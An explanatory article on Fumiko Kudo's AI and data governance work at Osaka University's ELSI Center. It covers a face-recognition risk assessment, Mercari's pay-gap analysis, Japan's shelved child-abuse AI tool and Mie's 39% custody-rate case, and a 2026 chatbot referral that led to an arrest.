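# Fumiko Kudo's work on AI governance at Osaka University's ELSI Center

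## Kudo's role and how the ELSI Center assesses technology

Fumiko Kudo, a specialist in information law and public policy, is a specially appointed associate professor at the University of Osaka's Research Center on Ethical, Legal and Social Issues (ELSI Center) in Japan. Researchers at the Center look for the harms and disputes that a new technology may cause, ideally before anyone uses it, and work out how to address them. Kudo studies the governance of AI and data.

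Kudo came to the university from policy work. The OECD's profile *Fumiko Kudo* lists the World Economic Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Japan among Kudo's earlier posts. In 2023 Kudo organised the Digital Transformation Summit, an official G7 event for governments and companies. Kudo has also co-written several books in Japanese, including *AI and the Constitution*, *Robots, AI and the Law* and *Dignity and AI/Robots*.

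Alongside the university post Kudo has taken part in several public bodies. A profile slide in Kudo (2026), *Policy Trends in AI for Science*, a lecture at Tohoku University in July 2026, has four of them:

- the Cabinet Office's AI study group, which considered how Japan should regulate AI
- the Patent System Subcommittee of the economy ministry's Industrial Structure Council
- an education ministry working group on managing and sharing the research data behind AI-based science, as an expert member
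- Working Group 4 of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a code for companies that make general-purpose AI models

The Cabinet Office's *AI Study Group Member List* confirms the first role. It lists fourteen people from universities, law firms, technology companies, industry associations and a consumer group, with Yutaka Matsuo, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, as chair. The evidence for the other three roles is Kudo's own slide, which establishes membership but doesn't show what Kudo contributed.

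Japan's AI Act, promulgated on 4 June 2025 and fully in force from 1 September, aims to promote AI while dealing with its risks, and set up an AI Strategy Headquarters in the government. The Act relies on voluntary effort. Under Article 13, the headquarters adopted a guideline in December 2025 that encourages everyone involved with AI to develop and use it properly on their own initiative, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). The OECD says the study group's recommendations laid the groundwork for the Act, though Kudo was one of the group's fourteen members.

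At the group's fifth meeting, on 26 December 2024, Kudo presented the slides Kudo (2024), *Policy Trends on the Government's Proper Procurement and Use of AI*. Proper government procurement and use of AI was one of four principles that the then prime minister, Fumio Kishida, had set for the discussion that August. The others were to balance risk and innovation, keep the rules flexible, and fit them to international ones. Kudo noted that public purchasing amounts to some 10–15% of GDP in OECD countries, and that governments increasingly use it to advance other policies, such as environmental protection and gender equality. Governments could use purchasing to influence AI in the same way, since a supplier that wants government contracts has a reason to meet the government's conditions even where no law imposes them. The Japanese government adopted a guideline for buying and using generative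 AI in May 2025, but the timing alone does not show that Kudo's slides influenced it.

### The Center and its work with companies

ELSI stands for ethical, legal and social issues. In the ELSI Center's introductory slides, its director, Atsuo Kishimoto, breaks the term down into everyday questions: whether a technology is safe, whether it complies with current law, whether someone could misuse it, whether it could produce discrimination, what happens to personal data, whether society will accept it, whether anyone will benefit, and who is responsible if something goes wrong. Only one of these questions is squarely about compliance with existing rules. A company's lawyers can clear a product that users still find unfair or creepy, and much of the Center's work concerns such products.

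The university founded the Center in April 2020. The ELSI Center's *Annual Report 2024* describes its three divisions. The first does theoretical work on where the issues lie, how to govern them and which research methods suit them. The second, under Kishimoto, runs joint projects with researchers and companies. The third brings citizens' views to industry and government. In March 2025 the divisions had 6, 11 and 3 core staff respectively, plus a larger number of people with main posts elsewhere, from fields as varied as constitutional law, clinical philosophy and musicology.

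Much of the Center's work is with companies. Between April 2020 and March 2025 it took on ten joint or contract research projects with nine companies: the advertising group Dentsu, the online marketplace Mercari, the electronics firm NEC, the broadcaster NHK's research laboratories, Ricoh, PwC Consulting (twice, on quantum technology and on food), the surveying firm Kumonos, Mitsubishi Electric, and a laboratory of the telecoms group NTT. In January 2025 the university and Mercari announced a joint institute inside the Center, to open that July. It was the university's first joint institute with a company in the humanities and social sciences. These arrangements let researchers see products and data that outsiders rarely see, but they also mean that the Center often studies its own partners.

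The Mitsubishi Electric project is the closest to current AI. It began in May 2024 and concerns ELSI risk assessment for particular uses of generative AI. The partner is the company's Information Technology R&D Center, according to the ELSI Center's *Co-Creation Research Projects*. At a public forum in January 2025, Shunichi Sekiguchi of Mitsubishi Electric spoke about how the company handles governance and ELSI risks when it uses generative AI. The ELSI Center does not name its researchers on the project, and there is no evidence that Kudo took part, so the credit belongs to the Center as a whole.

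### A risk assessment, step by step

One of the Center's assessments concerned its own university's plan to let students and staff open doors with their faces. The university announced in December 2023 that the system would soon be available. The Center's researchers learned of the plan from the press release, according to Kishimoto's slides, and contacted the office that runs the university's digital projects. Ethics committees normally review research on human subjects but not teaching or administration, and a door system counts as administration. About ten people from the Center assessed the system between January and March 2024. Kishimoto, Tanaka and six colleagues (2024) published the result as *Risk Assessment of OUID (Osaka University IDentity) System*, which does not list Kudo as an author.

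To use the face-recognition system, a person reads the privacy policy, consents and uploads a photograph. A camera at the door converts the person's face into numerical features, and software compares them with those of the stored photograph. The door opens if the similarity score passes a threshold. The university planned to delete the pictures taken at the door after about two weeks. Nobody has to enrol, because the old card keys still work. The trial, at 27 entrances, was due to start in June 2024.

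The team first asked whether an assessment was worth the time and money. This step is called threshold analysis in privacy impact assessment, the established procedure on which the Center drew. The team decided to go ahead because the system was new to the university, it used fairly sensitive data, and many kinds of people pass through a campus. It then limited the scope, leaving out cybersecurity, which the university was handling separately, and possible later uses such as library loans and attendance records, which would each need their own threshold analysis.

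The team then listed who could be affected. Besides students and staff, the list included children at the campus nursery and their parents, canteen workers, delivery and maintenance contractors, applicants sitting entrance exams, neighbours, foreign visitors and patients of the university hospitals. Using this list, each member separately wrote down possible harms, who would suffer each one and what that person would want to protect. As a prompt, they used ten questions that the Center had drawn up with NEC, including whether face recognition is necessary at all and whether people who cannot or will not use it are treated fairly.

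This produced 57 risks, which the group merged into 13. The largest cluster, 21 of the 57, concerned poor explanation and had little to do with the technology failing. People might believe that the university was watching them or would use their pictures for something else, or that they no longer had any other way in. Eight risks concerned recognition errors, where the door stays locked for an authorised person or opens for someone else. Others included impersonation at enrolment, trouble for people with visual impairments or without Japanese, and consent that is not really free because a whole office is under pressure to sign up.

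Each of the 13 then got two scores from 1 to 4, one for impact and one for likelihood, and the product of the two gave the size of the risk. The team agreed rough yardsticks beforehand. For mental distress, impact ran from slight discomfort (1) through temporary harm (2) and harm that needs treatment (3) to irreversible harm (4). For likelihood, the steps were under 1% of people, 1% or more, 10% or more, and 50% or more. The product determined the response:

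| Impact | Very low likelihood (1) | Some likelihood (2) | Fairly high likelihood (3) | Very high likelihood (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (4) | 4: reduce if possible | 8: must act | 12: must act | 16: must act |
| Serious (3) | 3: reduce if possible | 6: reduce if possible | 9: must act | 12: must act |
| Limited (2) | 2: optional | 4: reduce if possible | 6: reduce if possible | 8: must act |
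| Negligible (1) | 1: optional | 2: optional | 3: reduce if possible | 4: reduce if possible |

A harm that temporarily upsets 10% of people scores 2 × 3 = 6, and the university should reduce it where it can. If it affects half of them, the score is 8 and the university has to act. The members scored a reasonable worst case for each risk, assuming that card keys stayed available. Four risks were rated "must act", eight "reduce if possible" and one optional.

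The team asked the digital office what it had already done and drew up twelve countermeasures. Most are cheap, such as briefings, a notice beside each camera, a contact desk, an English privacy policy and the shortest possible storage of entry logs. The shrewdest is that the university should protect free consent by forbidding departments from making enrolment or usage rates a performance target. The team then scored all 13 risks again as if every countermeasure were in place, and no "must act" risk remained. Kishimoto and colleagues concluded that the system probably carried no risks unacceptable to the university.

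That conclusion depends on the second round of scores, which is a forecast. The people who proposed the countermeasures also judged how well they would work, and the result holds only if the university carries out all twelve. The Center's members identified the risks, and consulting users is listed as a countermeasure for the university to carry out. The paper acknowledges that the list cannot go beyond what the participants were able to imagine, that the remaining risks are not zero, and that a further assessment after launch is essential.

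The Center's independence is less clear. The report describes the Center as a third party, but it belongs to the same university, and its partner NEC supplied the face-recognition service and helped develop the assessment method. The report discloses that one author, Takanori Tanaka, was on secondment from NEC but had no direct link to the department that supplied the technology. These ties don't make the scores wrong, but they are a reason to value the published list of risks, which any reader can check for gaps, above the verdict.

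### The pay gap at Mercari

Kudo's best-documented work with a company examines a decision the company had already made. Mercari runs a popular Japanese app for selling second-hand goods. In 2023 it found that women earned less than men in the same kind of job at the same grade, and raised women's pay to narrow the gap. The news drew wide coverage and, on social media, questions about the method. Kudo, Kitagawa and colleagues (2024) set out to answer those questions in *Illuminating Gender Disparities through HR Data*. According to *New ELSI Note Released*, a notice from Mercari's research arm, Mercari R4D, the five authors appear in random order, so Kudo's name at the front does not indicate a lead author.

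Mercari's staff did the analysis. Kudo and other co-authors documented it and presented it to three outside experts, who also became co-authors: an economist from a development research institute, a researcher from the National Institute for Environmental Studies and a member of Waseda University's graduate school of economics. The experts met Mercari's staff online for ninety minutes in November 2023.

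Since 2022 Japanese law has required companies with more than 300 employees to publish women's average pay as a percentage of men's. At Mercari the difference between the two averages was 37.5%. This figure mixes two things, since women may hold lower-paid jobs or may earn less in the same jobs. To separate them Mercari used multiple regression, a method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. In outline the model was

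log(pay) = a + b × female + c × (other factors) + error

where "female" is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The other factors available to the model were age, foreign nationality, months since joining, months since the last promotion, type of job and grade. If b is negative, women earn less than men who match them on everything else in the model. It was negative, and changing "female" from 1 to 0 moved predicted pay by about 7% on average. Mercari called this the unexplained gap. The rest of the 37.5% came mainly from the fact that more men held the higher grades.

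Mercari ran the same model on the salary in each person's original job offer and found a gap of about 9%. It had seen no difference between men and women in evaluations after hiring, so it concluded that most of the pay gap arose at hiring. Later interviews suggested two causes. The company had adjusted some offers that were far from the candidate's previous salary, which would reproduce other employers' pay gaps, and men tended to negotiate harder.

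In August 2023 Mercari raised the pay of the women concerned, using a budget separate from ordinary raises and without cutting any man's pay. To set the amounts, it used a second, hierarchical Bayesian model that estimates the gap for each job category and each person instead of one average for everyone. Managers treated the output as a guide and also weighed qualitative factors. High performers gained the most, rather than every woman receiving a flat 7%. The unexplained pay gap fell to about 2.5%.

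The experts' questions are the most useful part of the report because several concern what the 7% means. One expert pointed out that grade works much like a pay table, so a model that includes it will naturally fit well (this one accounted for about 92% of the variation). The model also compares people within a grade, so if Mercari had been slow to promote women, it would count the resulting loss of pay as explained. The firm says it is considering longer-term measures to address the shortage of women in higher grades, but neither the 7% nor the 2.5% measures that shortage.

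Hiring could also affect the pay gap. If a company wants more women but cannot find enough experienced ones, it may recruit women earlier in their careers, and their pay will be lower at the same grade even if nobody discriminates. Mercari's staff doubted that this had happened. Departures could make the gap look smaller than it is. If the most capable men tend to leave for better jobs, the male average falls, and the true gap is larger than 7%. Mercari knew that men left more often but had not analysed their performance, and promised to do so. The drop from 9% at hiring to 7% later does not show that women advance faster, because many offer records were missing and the two figures cover different sets of people.

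In the slides *Correcting the Gender Gap with In-House Data* (Kudo, 2024), Kudo presented the exercise that summer as third-party evaluation by experts. That description is fair if read narrowly, since outsiders asked real questions and the answers are public, including the weaknesses. But the workshop was closed and formed part of a joint research project with Mercari. The report records a discussion of the model rather than a new run of it on the data, so readers can learn how Mercari got 7% but cannot check the figure.

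Kudo and colleagues are cautious about whether other firms could do the same. Mercari already had clear rules for evaluation and pay, had kept the necessary data, and had executives willing to spend money on the result. They suspect that few Japanese companies have all of these. Each firm will need a model that fits its own pay system, but if every firm picks its own variables, job seekers and investors cannot compare the results. They therefore recommend that companies at least publish the variables along with the figure. They also argue that the subject belongs under ELSI, because debate about personnel data usually sets efficiency against employees' privacy, while here the same kind of data served equality.

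### Who wrote what

Both of these reports belong to ELSI NOTE, the Center's numbered series of short, free reports, mostly in Japanese. The series has many authors, and readers could easily credit Kudo with her colleagues' work. They are most likely to do so with the Center's two overviews of generative AI, which she did not help write. Katirai, Ide and Kishimoto (2023) wrote the first, *An overview of the Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues (ELSI) of Generative AI*, a few months after ChatGPT's release. According to the Center's *Annual Report 2023*, the national newspaper Asahi Shimbun covered the Center's survey of the issues that April. The second overview, *Overview of Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues (ELSI) in Generative AI* (Kishimoto, Katirai and Ide, 2023), covers policy around the world.

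Kudo has also co-written notes on subjects other than AI in the ELSI Center's *ELSI NOTE* series. NOTE 55 compares how Nintendo launched its Switch 2 console in Japan and the United States, and NOTE 58 covers Mercari's educational activities.

| ELSI NOTE | Date | Subject | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | April 2023 | Generative AI, overview of issues | Katirai, Ide, Kishimoto |
| 30 | September 2023 | Generative AI, policy worldwide | Kishimoto, Katirai, Ide |
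| 36 | January 2024 | Pay gap at Mercari | Kudo, Kitagawa, Hayashi, Makino, Kishimoto |
| 43 | June 2024 | Face-recognition entry | Kishimoto, Tanaka and six others |
| 55 | 2025 | Launch of the Nintendo Switch 2 | Kudo, Nagato, Kishimoto |
| 58 | August 2025 | Mercari's educational activities | Kudo, Ota, Saito, Kishimoto |
| 60 | September 2025 | AI tools for child abuse cases | Kishimoto, Kudo |
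| 70 | May 2026 | Chatbot consultations, reports to police and news coverage | Kudo |

Kudo has two known notes on AI itself. Kudo wrote NOTE 60 with Kishimoto and was the sole author of NOTE 70, *Issues around AI Consultation, Reporting and News Coverage* (2026). Kudo's name does not appear on any of NOTES 61 to 67 in the ELSI Center's news list, but the list shortens several entries to a first author and "et al."

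## AI tools for child abuse cases and when to stop them

Child guidance centers are Japanese public offices that receive reports of child abuse and decide whether to intervene. Their most serious decision is whether to take a child under 18 into temporary custody, which removes the child from home for safety, in principle for up to two months. In fiscal 2022, centers nationwide handled 214,843 abuse cases and took children into temporary custody because of abuse 29,860 times, about once for every seven cases.

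A child left at home may be injured or killed, and a needless removal harms a family. Parents fight removals in court. In November 2025 judges dismissed a couple's ¥3.85 million damages claim over their son's custody in Tokyo. Since June 2025 a center that removes a child without the parents' consent has had to ask a judge for a warrant, beforehand or within seven days (PwC Consulting, 2026). Courts approve 99% of these requests, according to a report carried by the Saitama Shimbun in July 2026.

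Staff fill in a risk assessment sheet of about six pages and weigh it against everything else they know to reach a decision. AiCAN (2021), a company that makes software for this work, surveyed centers for the health ministry and found that about half of their staff had less than three years' experience. Busier centers tended to have more newcomers. Ministers had already decided in March 2019 to speed up developing AI to help staff judge how urgent a case is.

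In *A look back at media coverage of AI for child abuse assessment*, NOTE 60 in the Center's series, Kishimoto and Kudo (2025) examine two such tools, one national and one in Mie Prefecture. News in March 2025 that the government had shelved the national tool reminded many people of a girl's death in Mie two years earlier, and both stories left the impression that AI had failed. The two systems are separate. AiCAN, which supplies the Mie tool, says it had no part in the national one, though it had drafted a specification for a tool of this kind as part of its ministry study.

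### The national tool

The Children and Families Agency, the national body for child policy, oversaw the national tool, which cost about ¥1 billion over several years. Developers trained it on about 5,000 records of abuse cases. Staff answered yes or no to 91 items on topics such as whether the child had an injury, where it was and how the parents behaved. The software returned scores from 0 to 100 for measures including the need for temporary custody and the chance that abuse would recur. A prototype was nearly complete by March 2024.

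Centers in ten local governments then tried the tool on 100 real past cases. Senior staff judged 13 of the custody scores too high and 41 too low, which is the more dangerous error. In another 8 cases the tool gave a range too wide to use, so 62 of the 100 results were doubtful.

Part of the trouble was that the inputs were yes-or-no answers, which cannot record how bad something is. A faint bruise on the cheek and a severe one both count as "yes", so if the other 90 answers also match, the software has to give the two children the same score. At best, that score is something like an average over past children with the same answers, which will be too low for the worst cases and too high for the mildest. This could account for both kinds of complaint in the trial, although the published figures are too coarse to confirm it.

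Some important facts, such as weight loss, were missing. The agency's outside experts thought that staff could not realistically enter any more items to cover them.

The trial used the judgment of senior staff as the standard for the tool's scores. Nobody compared the scores with what later happened to the children, so where a score and an official disagreed, the official may sometimes have been wrong. English-language coverage still described the trial as a test of accuracy. Sakamaki (2025), in *Japan postpones deploying AI tool to detect child abuse amid high error rates*, reported that the tool was incorrect in about 60% of cases, and Unseen Japan's *Japan Cancels Billion-Yen AI Child Abuse Detection System After Failed Tests* put the failure rate at 62%.

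This doesn't make the tool fit for use. Staff who distrust most of its scores will ignore it or, worse, follow it against their judgment. In December 2024, about two months before newspapers reported the decision, the agency announced that it was postponing the tool for much the same reasons. It said that centers were unlikely to use the tool and that its accuracy was too low to rule out harm to children. Unseen Japan's headline incorrectly calls the postponement a cancellation.

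Kishimoto and Kudo point out that design work began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and that software was then much worse at extracting information from ordinary prose. The agency now wants a tool that learns from written case notes, which can record how large a bruise is. It also obtained money in the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget for a national system that transcribes and summarises interviews and phone calls. Transcription is a more modest aim, because it saves staff time and leaves them to decide about custody.

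It is unclear how far the national replacement has progressed by late 2026. Some local governments already use AI for record-keeping. As part of its plan for using ICT in child guidance centers, Saitama Prefecture budgeted about ¥11.6 million for fiscal 2026 to run speech recognition. Its target is a 33% cut in the time needed to write up a phone call. The communications ministry describes a system in Edogawa, a ward of Tokyo, that transcribes calls as they happen, flags words such as "abuse" and lets a supervisor step in.

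### The 39% figure in Mie

Mie Prefecture began work on a standard risk assessment after two babies died of abuse there in 2012, and its centers adopted the assessment in 2014. Researchers at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology later used about 6,000 of the resulting records to build AiCAN, a tablet app that the company is named after. Staff can use the app to share photographs and notes from a home visit, and it estimates, among other things, how severe the abuse is and how likely it is to recur. The prefecture introduced AiCAN at all its centers in 2020 and said then that the time taken for the first response to a report had fallen from about 26 hours to 10, though these figures came from best-practice cases.

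The app also shows a past custody rate:

past custody rate = similar past cases in which the center took the child ÷ all similar past cases

Cases count as similar if the answers on their prefectural risk sheets follow much the same pattern. The 39% reported in the news came from this comparison.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2022 | A nursery reports bruises on a girl's cheeks and ears. The center decides against temporary custody and chooses to monitor the family |
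| The next day | The app shows a past custody rate of 39% |
| July 2022 | The girl stops attending nursery |
| December 2022 | The nursery, worried that it has not seen her for months, asks the center to act. The center phones the mother and gets no answer |
| 17 May 2023 | The center realises that it has not seen the girl for about ten months |
| 26 May 2023 | The girl, aged four, dies in hospital |
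| 29 June 2023 | Police arrest her mother on suspicion of injury resulting in death |
| March 2024 | The prefecture's review committee publishes its report |

A rate of 39% means that staff had removed the child in 39 of every 100 similar cases. It is not the probability that the girl would come to harm, and it does not show that the other 61 children were safe. Past decisions also depended on things other than danger. Two of Mie's centers had shelters, which held 35 children in all. Takaoka warned in a government-funded study of Mie's data that a shortage of places could stop staff from taking children they wanted to protect. Suppose staff wanted to take 60 of 100 similar children but had room for only 39. The app would then show 39% for the next such child, and anyone who took this for a measure of risk would let the past shortage influence the new decision.

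The 39% figure was not especially low, though it would seem so to someone who treats 50% as the dividing line. In fiscal 2024, Mie's centers handled 2,051 abuse cases and took children into custody for abuse 507 times, a ratio of about 25%, according to Mie Prefecture's annual report on protecting children from abuse (2025). The year is different and the two totals do not match case for case, but the comparison suggests that staff had removed children more often than usual in cases like the girl's.

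The figure may also have rested on bad data. Mie's review committee (2024) found in its report on the death that staff had ticked "no" on the risk sheet for items they had not checked. If those answers went into the calculation, the app matched the girl with children who had fewer known dangers, and the rate probably came out too low. Kishimoto and Kudo do not mention this, though it is directly relevant to their view that the underlying data needed attention first.

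The review committee found that staff had hardly used the AI in deciding to leave the girl at home, although early press reports implied that the 39% had led the center to do so. Reporters made the same assumption when they questioned the governor in July 2023, and the governor replied that the AI's figures were only a reference. Results normally arrived the next day because of how the centers ran the system (AiCAN says the software itself can show them at once), and the log-in records showed no sign that the caseworker or a superior had looked at the analysis on the day. Staff mostly used the tablets to share pictures and notes.

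The committee mainly criticized how people handled the case. Staff had spoken to the mother at the front door, trusted her cooperative manner and never inspected the place where the injury had supposedly happened. A change of caseworker in April 2022 interrupted plans to support her. From December 2022 the center had clear signs of growing danger, but for five months it did not try to see the child.

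The committee recommended better data, better software and more training so that staff would use the AI more. The case offers little support for that advice. The head of the center later said that the 39% figure had matched the experts' sense of the case, so seeing it sooner might well have confirmed the decision to leave the girl at home. The committee's other recommendations, such as written reasons for leaving a child at home and regular reassessment afterwards, much more directly address the failures it had documented.

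### Was the AI a scapegoat?

Kishimoto and Kudo argue that the coverage made the AI a scapegoat because reporters got the order of events wrong, which shifted blame to the software and drew attention away from the staff who had made the decision. They suggest that the combination of a child's death and an unfamiliar technology may have encouraged a moral panic, an excessive reaction to a perceived threat. Kudo's 2026 note on chatbot consultations also discusses news coverage of a case involving a child guidance center.

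Kishimoto and Kudo are clearly right about the decision of February 2022, since the 39% figure appeared the next day and cannot have caused it. Their conclusion is less certain for the following fifteen months. The figure stayed in the system without an update throughout that period because the center had not managed to meet the family again, and the log-in evidence that the committee cites covers only the day of the decision. Nobody has established whether the unalarming-looking figure helped keep the case a low priority for the center. Kishimoto and Kudo also rely on a few news reports and a press conference rather than a systematic sample, so it is hard to know how widespread the misreading was.

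Other researchers had worried about the opposite problem, that staff would trust such tools too much. Kotani, Yonemura and colleagues (2021), in a paper on the ethics of using AI against child abuse, named Mie and Edogawa as early users and analysed the risk of growing dependence on AI. They also examined the risks of widening what staff assess and of treating software as if it could make moral judgments. The Mie death does not refute their concern about dependence, because staff who never consulted a figure are not evidence of how staff would act after seeing one. Inexperienced staff, of whom the centers have many, also have less knowledge of their own to check a figure against.

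The danger of dependence may have grown since. To correct too little use of the AI, Mie's plan to prevent another such death directed centers to make sure they check its risk rating, which could lead them to depend on it too much. By September 2025 the emphasis seemed to have moved away from AI. The prefecture's annual report describes a revised risk sheet, fresh assessments when a family's situation changes, and a new rule that someone must see the child in person after a report of abuse, but its account of the year's measures does not mention AI.

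Kishimoto and Kudo also doubt that the government was right to put AI for urgent decisions ahead of basic work such as using case data and scoring risk consistently. They base this on AiCAN's survey, in which more than nine in ten of the centers that replied did not analyse or use their own case data. Almost all had a risk sheet, but they filled it in at different stages and in different ways, and only about a tenth of those using one took steps to keep the scoring consistent.

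Their doubt is well founded. Before the national tool was built, health ministry slides had already listed data quality, standardisation and disagreement between AI and veteran staff as problems. Plain records can be useful even without a score for each child, since Mie's analysis of its own data found that temporary custody reduced repeat reports of abuse. But after nearly eight years of using a standard risk assessment, staff in Mie still entered "no" for things they had not checked. Basic data work has to include how people fill in the form, and it would not by itself have made anyone visit the girl.

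### Planning how to stop

Kishimoto and Kudo want officials to decide in advance when and how they would cut back or stop a public AI system, which they call the ELSI of withdrawal. Debates about public AI tend to be about whether to build and use a system rather than when to stop it. A withdrawal plan commits officials to act if the system doesn't work or the public doesn't accept it, whereas the Center's ELSI risk assessment looks for harms and ways to reduce them. Kishimoto and Kudo think a withdrawal plan is essential where a wrong score can lead to a child's death.

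Their proposal has two main parts. Officials would set go/no-go criteria before the results come in, so that they could not relax them afterwards. They would also review failures on a set form, recording why a project failed and what others should learn from it. For the national tool, such a review would cover at least the yes-or-no inputs, the missing items and the small number of training records. Ichiro Sato, a professor consulted by the press about the tool, likewise urged the agency to tell other ministries and local governments what went wrong.

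Kishimoto and Kudo think projects are hard to stop because of a belief that the Japanese administration does not make mistakes. If stopping a project means admitting a mistake, it damages the careers of the officials responsible, so they let weak projects continue. This is plausible, but Kishimoto and Kudo offer it as an impression and cite no evidence. Mie's child guidance center had explicitly rejected a version of this belief when it designed its risk assessment. According to its slides, staff were to drop the idea that they must never be wrong and accept that some removals would later prove unnecessary.

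The Children and Families Agency has also shown that it can change course. It held back the national AI tool, and on 1 December 2026 it announced that it would rebuild a separate system that lets employers check whether people who work with children have a record of sex offences. ITmedia NEWS (2026) reported that the agency had given up on repairing security flaws and that full operation would be delayed by about a year. But the agency made both decisions before full operation and promised a replacement each time. Ending a service that staff already depend on is harder, and the worry about infallibility may still apply there.

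Kishimoto and Kudo give no thresholds. The limits below are only illustrative and are applied to the results of the national trial. Results between the two limits would lead to one round of revision and a new test.

| Senior staff's verdict on 100 past cases | Go | Stop | Trial result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score too low | 5 or fewer | More than 15 | 41: stop |
| Score too low, too high or too wide to use | 20 or fewer | More than 40 | 62: stop |

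The small size of the trial does not change the answer. If the 100 cases were a random sample, the true share of scores that staff would call too low is between about 31% and 51% (a 95% confidence interval), well above the 5% limit. A pass would have been less conclusive. Five low scores out of 100 are compatible with a true share as high as about 11%, so officials who wanted to be confident that the true share was within the limit would need a larger trial before they released the tool.

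They could also have tested the idea before paying for most of the software. Senior staff could have tried to judge the need for custody in 100 old cases from each case's 91 yes-or-no answers alone, which would have taken a few days. Failure would have been a strong warning about the design, though not proof, because software can sometimes find patterns that people miss. The test would still have been a sensible first go/no-go point for a project of this size.

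Agreement with staff is a weak test once a tool is in use, because staff may start agreeing with it out of habit. A criterion for that stage would have to refer to what happens to children, for example by requiring a review whenever a child the tool scored low is later seriously hurt. Cutting back a tool's use can also be a small change. In Mie, a rule that the app hides any past custody rate more than a month old would have removed the 39% in March 2022 and left a blank where the center needed a new visit.

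## When a request to a chatbot leads to an arrest

A child guidance center in Mie did too little for a child in danger. In May 2026, a different center called the police soon after an 18-year-old phoned it, which she later said had surprised her. Kudo published NOTE 70 four days later, on 29 May, to ask how a private request for help had become a national news story so quickly and what each institution involved should change.

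According to press reports, the young woman's father, who managed a professional baseball team, grabbed her by the collar and pushed her down at their home in Tokyo while trying to stop a quarrel between her and her sister. She asked ChatGPT what to do, and it suggested a child guidance center. She phoned the center, which called the police. They arrested her father and released him within hours, and he resigned the next day. In a statement reported by the Associated Press (2026), the daughter said she was unhurt and had reconciled with her father. According to a newspaper that printed the full statement, she also said nobody had asked what she wanted before the center called the police.

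Kudo worked from news reports and warned that the facts were still unsettled. Some have since become clearer. On 9 June the police sent the case to prosecutors, apparently recommending leniency, and investigative sources told Jiji Press, a Japanese news agency, that the father had admitted the allegation. Jiji Press reported that prosecutors suspended the indictment on 15 June, citing the nature of the alleged assault and the circumstances. He will not stand trial over it unless they reopen the case, but the decision does not mean they found that nothing happened.

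The timing remains unclear. Jiji Press put the alleged assault at around 7 p.m. and the center's emergency call shortly after 7 p.m. If both times are right, the daughter's exchange with ChatGPT, the phone call and the center's decision together took minutes. The Associated Press, summarising the daughter's statement, reported that the police arrived hours later. The center would have had much less chance to explain anything in a few minutes than in a few hours.

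### From the chatbot to the center

Kudo thinks chatbots can help people who are abused at home. Victims of violence find it hard to judge whether to report it, and those under a relative's psychological control often blame themselves and hesitate to tell anyone. A chatbot lets them describe the problem without facing another person, and may help them recognise abuse early and find an office that can act.

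A person who thinks she is only asking for advice may start a process she cannot stop. Easier access to help can therefore leave people with less control over what happens to them. Kudo rejects longer chatbot warnings at this point, such as a notice that the center may tell the police, because many of the people asking are in crisis and already feel guilty. A list of everything that might happen to their family could lead them to keep quiet.

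Kudo also says that people who seek help have a right to know the consequences, including that a center may work with the police and may act to protect them even against their wishes. Staged explanation is meant to satisfy both demands by having the chatbot and the helpline tell people what they need to know at each step, rather than every risk at the start. Kudo does not say what the stages are or who is responsible for each.

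The May case shows why this needs settling. The center called the police, the decisive step, soon after the daughter first contacted it. A later explanation would have been kind, but it could not have informed her decision to phone. The right to know means little unless people learn the most important fact before the step that cannot be undone, even if the rest waits.

One short sentence might be enough to tell callers that the center can contact the police if it believes someone is in danger, even if the caller does not want it to. The chatbot could show this beside the phone number, or the person answering could say it before asking for details. In an emergency, staff would act first and explain as soon as they could. Center staff are probably better placed to tell callers, since they know what they are likely to do and can respond if the caller becomes frightened. The national child abuse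 hotline, 189, also accepts anonymous calls, so a caller could ask how the system works before giving a name, although the call center identifies the caller's area to transfer the call to a nearby center.

Nobody knows how many people such a sentence would put off. Kudo's claim that early warnings deter callers is plausible, but the note cites no study of it. Leaving the sentence out could also deter people. Kudo points out that if people who seek help feel abandoned after an intervention, others will hear about it and hesitate, and the same could happen if they feel misled. A trial could include the short sentence in only some referrals and compare how many people go on to call with and without it.

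OpenAI's systems look for signs of emotional distress in ChatGPT users and may show a small message offering support, according to the company's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*. A partner organisation, ThroughLine, supplies helplines that match the user's location. The user decides whether to contact one, and OpenAI does not share the conversation with the helpline or take part in what follows. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a less local practice, in which ChatGPT referred people with suicidal thoughts to a named service in the United States or Britain and to an international directory elsewhere.

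OpenAI said in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published a month before the arrest, that it contacts the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Press reports attribute the call in this case to the center, and none suggests that OpenAI made one.

The help page fits a crisis line better than it fits a child guidance center, which is a public authority with powers that a listening service does not have. The page describes a confidential service whose listeners, in the rare case of clear and immediate danger, try to work with the caller before involving emergency services. It refers users to each helpline's terms for exceptions to confidentiality, but a frightened teenager is unlikely to check them. It is also unclear whether ChatGPT offered the center through this helpline feature or named it in an ordinary answer.

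Kudo does not discuss why the daughter's age matters. At 18, she fell outside both the remit of Japanese centers, which deal mainly with children under 18, and the special rules for teenagers in OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), which apply to those aged 13 to 17. A good referral has to be to the right kind of office in the right country, and may need to include an explanation of that office's powers.

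OpenAI already uses something close to staged explanation in another feature. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how adult users can name someone for OpenAI to alert if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm. That person learns about the role in advance and must accept it. If the system later detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and trained staff review the case before any alert goes out. The user is told about the possible alert when choosing the feature and again just before it may happen. A child protection office cannot always offer that much choice, but it could often give the second notice.

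### From the center to the police

Centers and the police have worked more closely together since several grave abuse cases, and a health ministry notice of July 2018 told them to strengthen that cooperation. When a center's staff think a case is urgent, they may bring in the police. Kudo describes the two ways in which this judgment can go wrong:

- In a false negative, the danger is real, but staff decide that the matter is minor or that the person does not want them to intervene. The abuse continues and may get worse.
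- In a false positive, the case is not really urgent, but staff treat it as dangerous, and the family may suffer social punishment as a result.

At first, Kudo would have staff give priority to not missing danger, because death, serious injury and lasting trauma may be impossible to repair. A person who says that everything is fine may be speaking out of fear, guilt or dependence on the abuser, so staff cannot take the statement at face value. Once everyone is safe, staff should check the facts, explain what they have done, ask what the person wants and provide psychological care.

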